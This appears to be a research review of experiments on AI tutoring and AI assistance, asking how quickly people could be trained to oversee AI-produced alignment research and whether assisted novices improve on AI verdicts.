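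Students then retried the same question, and 65.4 percent got it right after a hint, compared with 91.2 percent after a human tutor and 93.0 percent after LearnLM. On the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic, the figures were 56.2 percent for hints, 60.7 for human tutors and 66.2 for LearnLM. The human tutors' lead over hints shrank from 26 points to less than five, so most of the original lead was a gain in performance rather than learning. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors is encouraging, but the interval around it runs from -1.4 to 12.4, so there may be no real difference.

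Qualified teachers vetted LearnLM's draft messages and sent about three-quarters of them unchanged. A review of all 3,617 drafts found only five factual errors. The teachers most often stepped in to change the pace, for example when LearnLM kept questioning a student who had run out of patience. The trial therefore measured the model and a teacher together, and an alignment course run the same way would take up the time of the experts it was meant to spare. Three of the five teachers interviewed said they had learned new ways of teaching from the drafts, which is weak evidence that AI can pass on skills to professionals too.

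Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, compared students who used an AI tutor with students who studied alone, a comparison that StudentBench lacks. They tested Medly, a commercial AI tutor, on science topics for GCSEs, the exams that English students take at about 16. For four weeks, one group had a Medly activity of about 30 minutes a week, while the other had 30 minutes a week to revise the same topic with any other materials they liked. On a test marked out of 35, the Medly group then averaged 13.95 and the other group 11.39, a difference of 0.33 SD.

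However, 31 percent of the students who took the first test did not take the second, and the loss was greater in the group without Medly. The trial understates Medly's benefit if the missing students in that group were mostly weak, and overstates it if they were mostly strong. Medly commissioned and paid for the evaluation. An AI system marked the answers first, and teachers then checked its marking. Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary.

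In a trial published in 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard compared an AI tutor with a physics class that already used good teaching methods, in which students work on problems together and get feedback from the lecturer. The Harvard Gazette's earlier article *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that 194 students took one lesson in class and another at home with the tutor, half of them starting at home. Students averaged 4.4 on a test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class.

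The students gained about twice as much with the tutor as in class. If they gained exactly twice as much, they started at 2.8 and gained 1.6 with the tutor and 0.8 in class. They also took less time with the tutor, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. The researchers had given the tutor all the correct solutions and supervised the sessions over Zoom. Kestin told the outlet that when he tried the tutor on homework, it seemed to help with basic problems but not advanced ones. The tutor was built on 2023 technology, so a current one might do better.

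These tests all came within weeks of the teaching, and most came within hours. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed 89 undergraduates for seven weeks after they had learned multiple regression, a statistical method. Before the teaching, all of them attempted questions with an AI system that withheld the answers. Over the next seven weeks they had three AI practice sessions, in one of three forms:

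- Some students answered questions that the system adapted to their earlier answers. They averaged 78.2 out of 100 on the final test.
- Some answered a fixed series of questions and got no feedback. They averaged 74.6.
- The rest asked the AI whatever they liked. They averaged 67.3.

Students with adapted questions did clearly better than students who directed the conversation themselves, by 0.92 SD, but their lead over students with fixed questions could be due to chance. A fixed list of questions without feedback hardly needs an AI system, so the result is better evidence for regular self-testing than for AI tutoring. Because every group used AI, the trial cannot show whether AI helps people remember. The students also kept practicing throughout, so it does not show how much of a skill people keep after seven weeks without using it. Free conversation did worst, which matters for plans to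 train overseers late because a busy trainee would probably use an AI assistant that way.

### Why a larger gain is not a compression factor

These trials mostly compared scores after a set amount of teaching, rather than the time students took to reach a set standard. So the Harvard result, in which students gained twice as much in no more time, doesn't show that AI tutoring halves training time.

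Testing students with and without an AI tutor after a fixed number of study hours measures the difference in their scores. The compression factor depends instead on how many hours each group needs to reach the required standard.

In the GCSE trial, the Medly students were 2.56 marks ahead after about two hours of study. The compression factor depends on how long the other students would have taken to catch up, which the trial doesn't show. If they had gained one more mark for each further hour of revision, they would have caught up after 4.56 hours in total, a compression factor of 2.3. If they had gained only a quarter of a mark an hour, they would have needed more than 12 hours, a factor of about six. If revising alone had already taught them all it could, they would never have caught up.

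These figures are also all for a standard of 13.95 out of 35. If the pass mark were 28, neither group would have been close to it, and the tutor's early lead might have grown or disappeared by the time students reached it. Kestin thinks his tutor is best used to introduce a topic before class, which leaves the harder work at its usual speed. If the introductory part of a 400-hour course takes 100 hours and a tutor halves it, the course still takes 350 hours, a compression factor of only 1.14.

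Of the five trials, only the Harvard one reported that students with the tutor needed less time. They also finished with higher scores, so the compression factor for reaching the class's average score on those two lessons was above one by an unknown amount. Every StudentBench session lasted an hour. Harrison and colleagues assigned about 30 minutes a week and counted how many questions students answered, and Akgun and Toker gave every group the same number of sessions. Eedi's platform recorded when students answered, but the trial's three measures of learning were based only on whether the answers were right.

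To measure how much an AI tutor shortens training, researchers would have to set the pass mark first, let people study with or without the tutor until they passed an unaided test, and compare the hours each group needed. Some evaluations of military tutoring systems from before the chatbot era came closer to this by comparing graduates with experienced staff.

### Long study, open problems and missing answer keys

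The tutoring in these trials was very brief compared with the training of a researcher. StudentBench gave each student one hour, and Medly about two. Students in the Eedi trial used the platform for an hour a week and saw a tutor only after a mistake or when they asked for one. Over months of study, trainees would also have to stay motivated without someone watching them over Zoom, and a mistaken idea from an early lesson could affect everything they learned afterwards. Kestin planned to test his tutor over a whole semester next.

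The final tests also consisted of questions with known answers. Akgun and Toker's test was the closest to research, because students had to choose predictors and compare statistical models in realistic cybersecurity problems, but even these problems were multiple-choice. An overseer may have to decide whether a study addressed the right question, which no student in these trials had to do.

Most of the tutors had reliable answers to work from. Kestin's tutor had the solutions, and LearnLM had an explanation of the likely misconception behind each wrong answer. The LearnLM team warns that its results are therefore limited evidence about subjects that depend on interpretation, such as history or literature.

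The AI tutors in StudentBench, by contrast, wrote their own practice problems and answer keys, and students could object to answers they thought were wrong. They objected to 2.4 percent of the math answers, including about 11 percent of those from GPT-5.4 mini, but to only 0.5 percent of the verbal reasoning answers. Nobody checked which objections were right. The verbal answers may have been better, or students may have missed more of the errors in them. A student can often check a math answer by reworking the problem, but one who has misread a passage may accept a wrong answer that comes with a convincing explanation. A trainee who asks an AI tutor whether an ambiguous alignment study is sound would have even less to check the answer against.

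## Experiments that take the AI away and test the learner alone

A trainee overseer would probably work with a general assistant as well as a system built to teach. The assistant will explain a study or review it for her, depending on what she asks. Several research teams have let people study or work with such an assistant and then tested them without it, usually alongside a comparison group that never had AI. In some of these trials, the people who had used AI did worse than the comparison group, and in others they did better.

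### Trials in which people did worse alone

Finding errors in code is among the tasks in these trials that most resemble an overseer's job. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested it with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks and were told to finish as fast as they could. Half had an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone could search the web. Immediately afterwards, they all took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code, and debugging (finding and diagnosing errors).

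The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations) lower than those without it, so the average programmer with AI did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the group without it. The AI group was not clearly faster, but all of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. They typically ran into three errors, compared with one for people with AI, and some of the errors forced them to work out ideas that later came up on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin did not preregister the breakdown by question type, so it is less reliable than the overall gap. Still, it is worrying for anyone who hopes people will learn to find flaws by watching an AI system do work that has few obvious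 ones.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems. People who lost the assistant solved 57 percent of them, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone throughout.

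That 17-point gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but a weak participant could easily pass by copying from GPT-5. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI, and the gap fell to six points (71 percent against 77). In the third, which used reading comprehension questions, the gap was 13 points (76 percent against 89).

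Participants could also skip problems without penalty, and Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence. In the first experiment, people who had earlier had access to AI skipped 20 percent of the final problems, compared with 11 percent for the others. So about half of the gap in solved problems came from skipping, and the rest from wrong answers. The difference in skipping was also clear in the reading experiment (8 percent versus 1 percent), but in the second fractions experiment it was small enough to be due to chance.

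Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why people gave up. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and people who never struggle with a problem may not find out what they can do. If overseers gave up in a similar way, it could matter a good deal, because understanding one confusing experiment might take an afternoon. However, the session lasted about a quarter of an hour, and participants received the same pay whether they tried or not, whereas someone whose job is to find flaws has more reason to persist.

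The assisted group's lower scores may partly reflect missed practice, and need not mean that AI damaged anyone's abilities. The comparison group had just done a dozen problems by themselves, while the assisted group had done fewer on their own. Missed practice is still a loss for training, because trainees are there to practice.

An earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), compared two versions of GPT-4 in Turkish high school math classes. One was a plain chatbot, and the other had guardrails and gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. According to Liu and colleagues, practicing with GPT-4 lowered students' scores when they later worked without it, and the guardrails partly prevented this. The difference between the two versions was 0.18 SD, so students learned noticeably more from the same model when it didn't give them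 the answer.

### Trials in which people did better alone

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. About half could use AI and had a ChatGPT account already open on their computers. The rest could use only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia. Everyone then answered five questions without help. About a week later, they answered ten more questions and wrote a second essay, again without help. Nobody had told them to expect another test.

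Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. The gain was 0.28 SD, or about a third of a question. On the second test, a week later, they were 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 SD, and graders rated their second essays 0.24 SD higher. If AI made no difference, a gain as large as the one on the first test would arise by chance about two times in a hundred, and a gain as large as the one on the second about seven times. About a third of the students allowed to use ChatGPT never did. Contractor and Reyes estimate larger gains among those who did, of 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD on the second.

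Cheating makes the first result less certain. Students in the AI group were more likely to admit looking up answers during the first test, and excluding the students who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody admitted to cheating in the second session, and the proctors saw none, so the later result is in one way better evidence that students learned something.

At the end, Contractor and Reyes asked the students how much difference AI made. Students who had not been allowed to use it guessed that it would have raised their second score by 25.5 points, more than six times the gain the researchers measured. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, which was close to the measured gain. Like the first group, people planning to train overseers with future AI systems have to guess about help they have not tried.

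*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit among 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. With an assistant running on GPT-4.1, people with less education did 1.24 SD better on this task, and people with more education did 0.83 SD better. Immediately afterwards, without AI, everyone had to explain the cause of the problem and recall details of the case.

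On these questions, less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 SD higher than similar people who had not. The more educated group had a smaller gain, which could be due to chance. If the two scores are roughly comparable, the less educated group kept about a seventh of the improvement they had with AI. The questions were also about the case people had just worked on, so they tested whether people understood that case, not whether they could diagnose another.

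Two trials with lawyers come closer to testing professional judgment. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues tested law students in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, which he discussed in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. Midwest Frontier AI, a blog, reports that students who had AI throughout did better than students who had it only at the end. That is encouraging, but both groups had AI at some point, so the comparison mainly tests when to introduce it. The blog also reports a leveling effect, in which AI improved the weakest students' work and may have made the strongest students' work worse. This would be a concern for a developer that chose its most able people as overseers.

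The other trial lasted much longer. Autor (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, registered a plan to recruit up to 350 junior and senior lawyers and give about two-thirds of them a specialized AI tool for their daily work. The lawyers would take two rounds of tests, three months apart. In each round they would write part of a patent for a new invention and critique two drafts, and expert raters would score the work without knowing who had used AI. According to Contractor and Reyes, a 2026 paper by Autor and colleagues, *Does AI assistance enhance or erode expertise?*, found that using the tool improved senior lawyers' later work without it, but not junior lawyers'.

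### What people did with the assistant

People used the same tool in very different ways, which averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted 24 of the 26 in the AI group into six patterns of use.

| What the programmer did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, pasted it in and asked nothing else | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
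| Asked a question or two at first, then let the AI write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Asked the AI again and again to check or fix the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together, and read both | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions until it made sense | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts, wrote the code and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |

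The two people who scored 86 percent had the AI write the code, as the four delegators did, but then spent a few more minutes asking about it. Someone reviewing AI-produced research could do the same, although two people are far too few to show that it works.

Repeated checking had the worst result and was also the slowest. The programmers who did this sent between five and fifteen messages each, but they used the AI to get rid of problems without finding out what had caused them. Those who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

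The AI users' scores average about 51 percent when weighted by the number of people in each pattern. The programmers without AI scored 15 percentage points higher, so their average was about 66 percent. The seven people who asked only about concepts therefore learned about as much as people without an assistant, and in about the same time (22 minutes against 23). Most of the good ways of using AI in this trial avoided harm but did not make learning faster.

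In Contractor and Reyes's trial, a research assistant read the students' chats and sorted the users by what they had asked for:

- Forty-six students worked with the AI. They mostly asked it to explain concepts, and then wrote the essay largely themselves. Software for detecting AI-written text flagged about a fifth of what they submitted.
- Seven had the AI do the work. They asked it to draft and edit the essay, and spent about a third less time reading and searching than the first group. The software flagged 86 percent of their text.
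- Twenty did both. The software flagged 57 percent of their text.

The seven students who delegated writing to AI submitted first essays 1.5 SD better than those of students without AI. A week later, writing alone, they had lost this advantage. They also scored 0.24 SD below students without AI on the second test, though with seven people this could easily be chance. Students who had only asked AI for explanations were still 0.24 SD ahead of students without AI on that test. Those who had done both were 0.28 SD ahead, although that figure is very uncertain. Letting AI write some of the essay may therefore do little harm if the student also uses it to understand the topic.

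These people chose their own patterns of use, so the differences may partly reflect who chose which pattern. Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how much this can matter. People who mostly asked GPT-5 for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone, people who asked for hints solved 76 percent, and people who said they had ignored it solved 89 percent. The comparison group also practiced without AI but solved only 77 percent. The people who ignored the assistant were presumably better at fractions or more determined, even though a pretest of three easy problems had found no clear difference in skill.

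The bias can also be in the opposite direction. The seven students who had AI do their work knew more about the topic beforehand than the students who used it for explanations, so we cannot assume that learners who delegate are weaker than those who ask good questions.

Randomized comparisons are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers gave everyone the same AI tool but steered some of them toward using it to learn. Steering raised later scores in four of the six. One of the four used Bastani and colleagues' guardrails. In the other three, a requirement to take notes added 0.13 to 0.14 SD, written guidance added 0.22 SD, and a fixed sequence of prompts added 0.78 SD. In one of the two remaining experiments, a tutor that guided programming students through their work taught them no more than ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written advice reduced how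 often students pasted in their questions but did not raise their exam scores. Overall, these results support the view that explanation teaches more than delegation and that trainers can influence which one people choose. They also suggest that trainers can't depend on advice alone to influence that choice.

### Why the results differ

The four trials with the most detailed results differed in several ways at once.

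| Trial | What the AI mostly did | Time | What people already knew | Delay before the test | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Wrote or fixed code for half the users, explained for the other half | Up to 35 minutes, with instructions to hurry | Programming, but not this library | None | 0.74 SD worse |
| Liu and colleagues | Gave answers (61% of users in the second experiment) | No reward for staying longer | Basic fractions and reading | None | 0.20 to 0.45 SD worse |
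| Contractor and Reyes | Explained, and sometimes also wrote | 35 minutes, nearly all of it used | Very little about the topic | None, then a week | 0.28 SD better, then 0.21 SD |
| Cruces and colleagues | Helped analyze a case and write a reply | About 21 minutes, at most an hour | No special knowledge needed | None | 0.17 SD better for the less educated, no clear change for others |

A good part of the difference comes from whether the AI explained things or did the task. Most of Liu and colleagues' participants took answers from the AI, while most of Contractor and Reyes's users asked it for explanations. This cannot account for all of it, though, because the programmers who asked only for explanations did no better than those without AI.

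Time probably matters as well. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students with and without AI spent about 33 of their 35 minutes on the topic. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching, so the time AI saved went back into learning. Outside a laboratory, they could have stopped early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI mainly harmed those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as classmates without AI scored as well as those classmates. Contractor and Reyes do not conclude from their own trial that wider use of AI would raise learning overall.

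The studies divide the same way by how they paid participants. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat amount, as did Liu and colleagues, so people earned nothing extra by learning. Contractor and Reyes gave students a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and Cruces and colleagues based part of people's pay on how they did on the questions without AI. This difference may matter as much as any in the table, because students who expect a reward for what they know have a reason to ask for an explanation even when an answer is available.

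The evidence on prior knowledge is harder to reconcile. In Argentina, people with less education showed the clearer gain, whereas among patent lawyers only the seniors improved. Differences between the tasks may explain this. The business case needed no special knowledge, and the AI may have made it easier to follow for people who would otherwise have been confused. Patent drafting depends on judgment built up over years. A senior lawyer can tell which phrases in an AI draft are better than her own and why, while a junior may accept good and bad suggestions alike and learn little.

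If that is right, it counts against the just-in-time assumption, because AI assistance would improve the judgment of people who already have some and do much less for newcomers. But the evidence is one trial, and Contractor and Reyes report only the direction of its results. The trial could also have found a clear gain among seniors but not juniors by chance, even if the true effects were similar. Juniors who did not improve did not necessarily get worse.

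Tests given immediately found harm in some trials and benefit in others, so delay cannot explain the difference. Little is known about retention. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gain shrank by nearly half in a week, measured in percentage points, though the change could be due to chance. The patent lawyers took their tests three months apart, but they could use the tool in between, so the trial does not show what they would have retained after a break from it.

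The tests also measured different kinds of learning. Contractor and Reyes mostly tested facts and concepts, which a student can learn by reading a clear explanation. Learning to debug depends more on making mistakes and finding out why. An assistant may well help people learn facts and concepts but get in the way of learning to debug, which would explain much of the disagreement. No trial has tested this by measuring both in the same people over a longer period.

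### Learning to oversee while under time pressure

A developer short of overseers might put newcomers to work at once and expect them to learn by supervising AI-produced studies. Their situation would be closer to that of Shen and Tamkin's programmers than Contractor and Reyes's students. The AI would already have done the research, the newcomers would have a queue to get through, and their manager would see how many studies they had reviewed long before anyone could tell how good their judgments were.

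Suppose she receives 20 studies a week and has 40 hours, or two hours for each. Asking the assistant about its choices until she understands them takes another half hour per study. She can then finish only 16 a week, and after ten weeks she is 40 studies behind. If she accepts the assistant's summaries instead, she keeps up. Shen and Tamkin's delegators made a similar trade, finishing about three and a half minutes sooner than people without AI but scoring roughly 27 percentage points lower on the quiz.

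The trainee would also see few errors of her own, because the AI would have made the decisions. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, since users would not even have to think about what to ask. This is a prediction, not a result, but it is reasonable because most current research agents are much more capable than the GPT-4o assistant in the trial, and better agents leave a trainee fewer obvious mistakes to learn from.

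A developer could reduce the problem by separating training from production. Trainees could study some cases without other work waiting, write down their own verdict before asking the AI for one, and use the time the AI saves them on routine work to ask why a study was designed as it was. Their pay or promotion could depend partly on what they can do without the AI. The trials give some support to each of these measures except the written verdict, which none of them tested. All these measures take time away from reviewing, and a developer that has left training until the last few months will have little time to spare.

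Even with these arrangements, the benefits in the trials are modest. A gain of 0.2 or 0.3 SD in knowledge of an unfamiliar topic would help newcomers learn the vocabulary and main ideas of alignment, but nobody in these trials became a competent judge of research. Most participants had an assistant for less than an hour, and the trial with the longest exposure found no gain among juniors. For now, developers have more reason to expect a general assistant to help existing experts and inform newcomers than to turn newcomers into experts while they work.

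## Experiments in which novices keep their AI help

Someone who favors waiting could reply that it hardly matters what trainees can do after the AI help is removed, because nobody plans to remove it. A developer needs correct judgments about AI-produced research. If a novice can make them with a good assistant, teaching her to make them alone would waste scarce time.

### The case for assisted judgment

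Many researchers who work on supervising AI hope for something similar. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the aim that a person with a well-designed AI assistant should do better than either would alone.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes sandwiching, a way to test this idea. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and experts judge the results only at the end. If a method kept passing this test, developers might eventually trust it on work that no expert can check.

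Bowman and colleagues ran their own small trial, in which people answered difficult exam questions, or questions about a story too long to read in the time allowed, while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. The results come from four people on each task, answering 100 questions. The researchers left out a fifth person in each group who had done very well unaided, because the test is meant for non-experts.

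This is evidence for the position, since people who lacked the necessary knowledge still improved on the model. However, the model was weak by today's standards, which left people plenty to correct. The researchers also had an answer key. Even if sandwiching eventually makes experts unnecessary, someone has to know the right answers while developers test whether it works.

### Novices in the laboratory and on paper

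*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer trial. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five practical biology tasks without a teacher. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

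Three of the tasks made up a core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed it, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

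After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that people with AI succeeded about 1.4 times as often on a typical task as people without it, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also consistent with no effect. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. AI probably helped somewhat, but it did not enable many novices to do the whole job.

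People who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. On another task, where the models often gave bad recommendations, people with AI started sooner but made the right choices about as often as people without it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

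Novices gained much more on written and computer-based biology questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent, which is between three and four times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds.

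Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison does not show that a novice with an assistant matches an expert with the same assistant.

The assisted novices also often did worse than the AI alone. On one test the AI scored 49 percent and the novices 25 percent, and on another the AI scored 61 percent and the novices 42. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which the novices scored 28 percent and the best model 21. But a few participants had found some of those questions online, so this exception is less convincing.

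Although 83 percent of the novices tried to verify what the AI told them, they were still badly overconfident. When they were completely sure of an answer, they were correct about 45 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that novices who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. That makes sense when the AI knows far more than the person, but it means that people do best on such a test by not checking the AI's answers.

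### Law students with AI tools

Legal work is closer to an overseer's job because it requires people to reach a judgment from documents. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested 127 upper-level law students on six tasks, such as analyzing a complaint and drafting a persuasive letter. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a tool that bases its answers on legal sources. AI raised productivity on five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50 to 130 percent.

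The students' work was also better on four of the six tasks. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the paper, reports improvements of 10 to 28 percent with o1-preview and 8 to 15 percent with Vincent AI. Much of the improvement was in clarity, organization and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the analysis on three tasks.

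The evidence on accuracy was mixed. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, or claims the AI had made up, compared with three in work done with Vincent AI. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) reports that the count for Vincent AI was about the same as for students working without AI. The students who submitted o1-preview's hallucinations were free to check them. A developer should therefore be careful about judging assisted overseers by how clear and well organized their reports are, since AI can improve both without making the verdict more accurate.

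### Which tasks resemble overseeing research

Differences between the tasks explain the gap between the two biology studies better than differences between the models, since both studies mainly used leading models from the first half of 2025. On a written task, a novice can copy a complete answer from an AI system, but in a laboratory she has to carry out the advice herself, and a mistake at one step can ruin the rest. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Some of the gap may also be chance, since the laboratory estimate is so uncertain.

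Overseeing research is mostly like the written tasks, because an AI system can read and write studies, code and transcripts. A novice with a good assistant would probably produce competent-looking reviews within days. But novices improved so much on the written tasks because the AI was answering the questions for them, which is fine if the developer only wants answers but little use if it wants someone to check the AI. An overseer also lacks the clear feedback that the laboratory novices got when their work passed or failed a physical test.

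One of Zhang and colleagues' tests was closer to reviewing a study. Participants received the key published paper and had to use it in a long design problem. People without AI scored 58 percent and people with AI scored 53 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps AI helps less with interpreting a paper than with finding the relevant knowledge. But this is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, the models did not have the paper, and some models refused to help.

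### How teams of people and AI compare with AI alone

Most trials of AI assistance compare people's performance with and without it. Justifying assisted judgment also requires comparing assisted people with the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that allowed both comparisons. They measured the differences in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations and corrects for small samples.

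On average, people with AI did 0.64 SD better than people alone, but 0.23 SD worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 SD better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 SD worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single set of experiments. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI alone with 73 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. On bird photographs, people alone were 81 percent accurate, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In nearly all the experiments in the review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the advice.

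These experiments are old. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that most of them used simple classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, and that their results varied enormously. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Chatbots can explain themselves and answer questions, so one might have hoped that people would work better with them.

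*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same three researchers, gives little support to that hope. It covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all absent from the earlier review. People with AI did 0.53 SD better than people alone, but 0.35 SD worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is based on only 54 experiments and falls to 0.20 SD without the outliers. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks of their work. Because the review includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of the models tested are probably a year or more old.

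Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation across very different experiments, but it suggests that a novice may be more useful doing her own part of the task than giving a second opinion on all of it.

### When a person improves on the AI

Suppose an AI assistant gives a verdict of sound or unsound on each of 1,000 studies, and 100 of its verdicts are wrong. A human overseer sees each verdict and can overturn it. The number of errors left is:

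errors left = AI's errors − wrong verdicts she corrects + right verdicts she overturns

A novice who always defers to the AI changes none of its answers, so exactly 100 errors remain. The developer has paid for human oversight but gets the same error rate as the AI alone. The table compares this novice with two hypothetical overseers who sometimes disagree with the AI.

| Overseer | Wrong verdicts corrected (of 100) | Right verdicts overturned (of 900) | Errors left |
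|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who always defers | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Novice who uses her own judgment | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Expert | 60 | 18 | 58 |

The second novice is right in 40 cases where the AI is wrong, but she still makes the result slightly worse because she cannot tell them from the 45 where she is wrong and the AI is right. To improve on the AI, an overseer must be right in some cases where it is wrong and must know well enough which cases those are. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, some of the strongest law students in Schwarcz's other trial produced worse drafts when they accepted AI revisions, so they apparently lacked the second ability.

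This gets harder as the AI improves. If the assistant made only 20 errors in 1,000 verdicts, and the expert corrected errors and overturned correct verdicts at the same rates as before, she would correct 12 errors and introduce about 20. That would leave about 28 errors, more than the AI made alone. An overseer who was good enough for one generation of AI could therefore make the next generation's verdicts less accurate.

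The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but some are worse than others. If the AI's 100 errors were all approvals of unsound studies, the second novice would stop 40 of them but also delay 45 sound studies. The novice who always defers would stop none. Many developers should accept those delays to stop the unsound studies, and they could send the disputed studies to someone more experienced.

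Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved a limit on how well a procedure can replace the overseer's judgment on yes-or-no questions. They assume that the human and the AI each give well-calibrated probabilities, so that things either party calls 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. Any fixed rule for combining those probabilities will in some situations do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. A rule that works therefore also needs information about how the two parties' errors are related. Peng and colleagues identify one arrangement with a guarantee, in which one party corrects only the other's obvious errors. That would suit a novice, but the errors that matter most in AI-produced alignment research are probably not obvious.

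*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, provides the best evidence that non-experts can still add something. People recruited online judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. Their majority vote was right on 80.6 percent of the sentences, while an AI judging the same sentences was right on 87.7 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the people were right on 71.3 percent and the AI on 60.5 percent. Using the people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

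In this experiment, people did not need to know when the AI was wrong, because its confidence score showed which cases to give them. When they could also see search results and quotations the AI had gathered, overall accuracy rose to 91.3 percent. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. A novice may therefore do better with an assistant that finds evidence than with one that gives a verdict.

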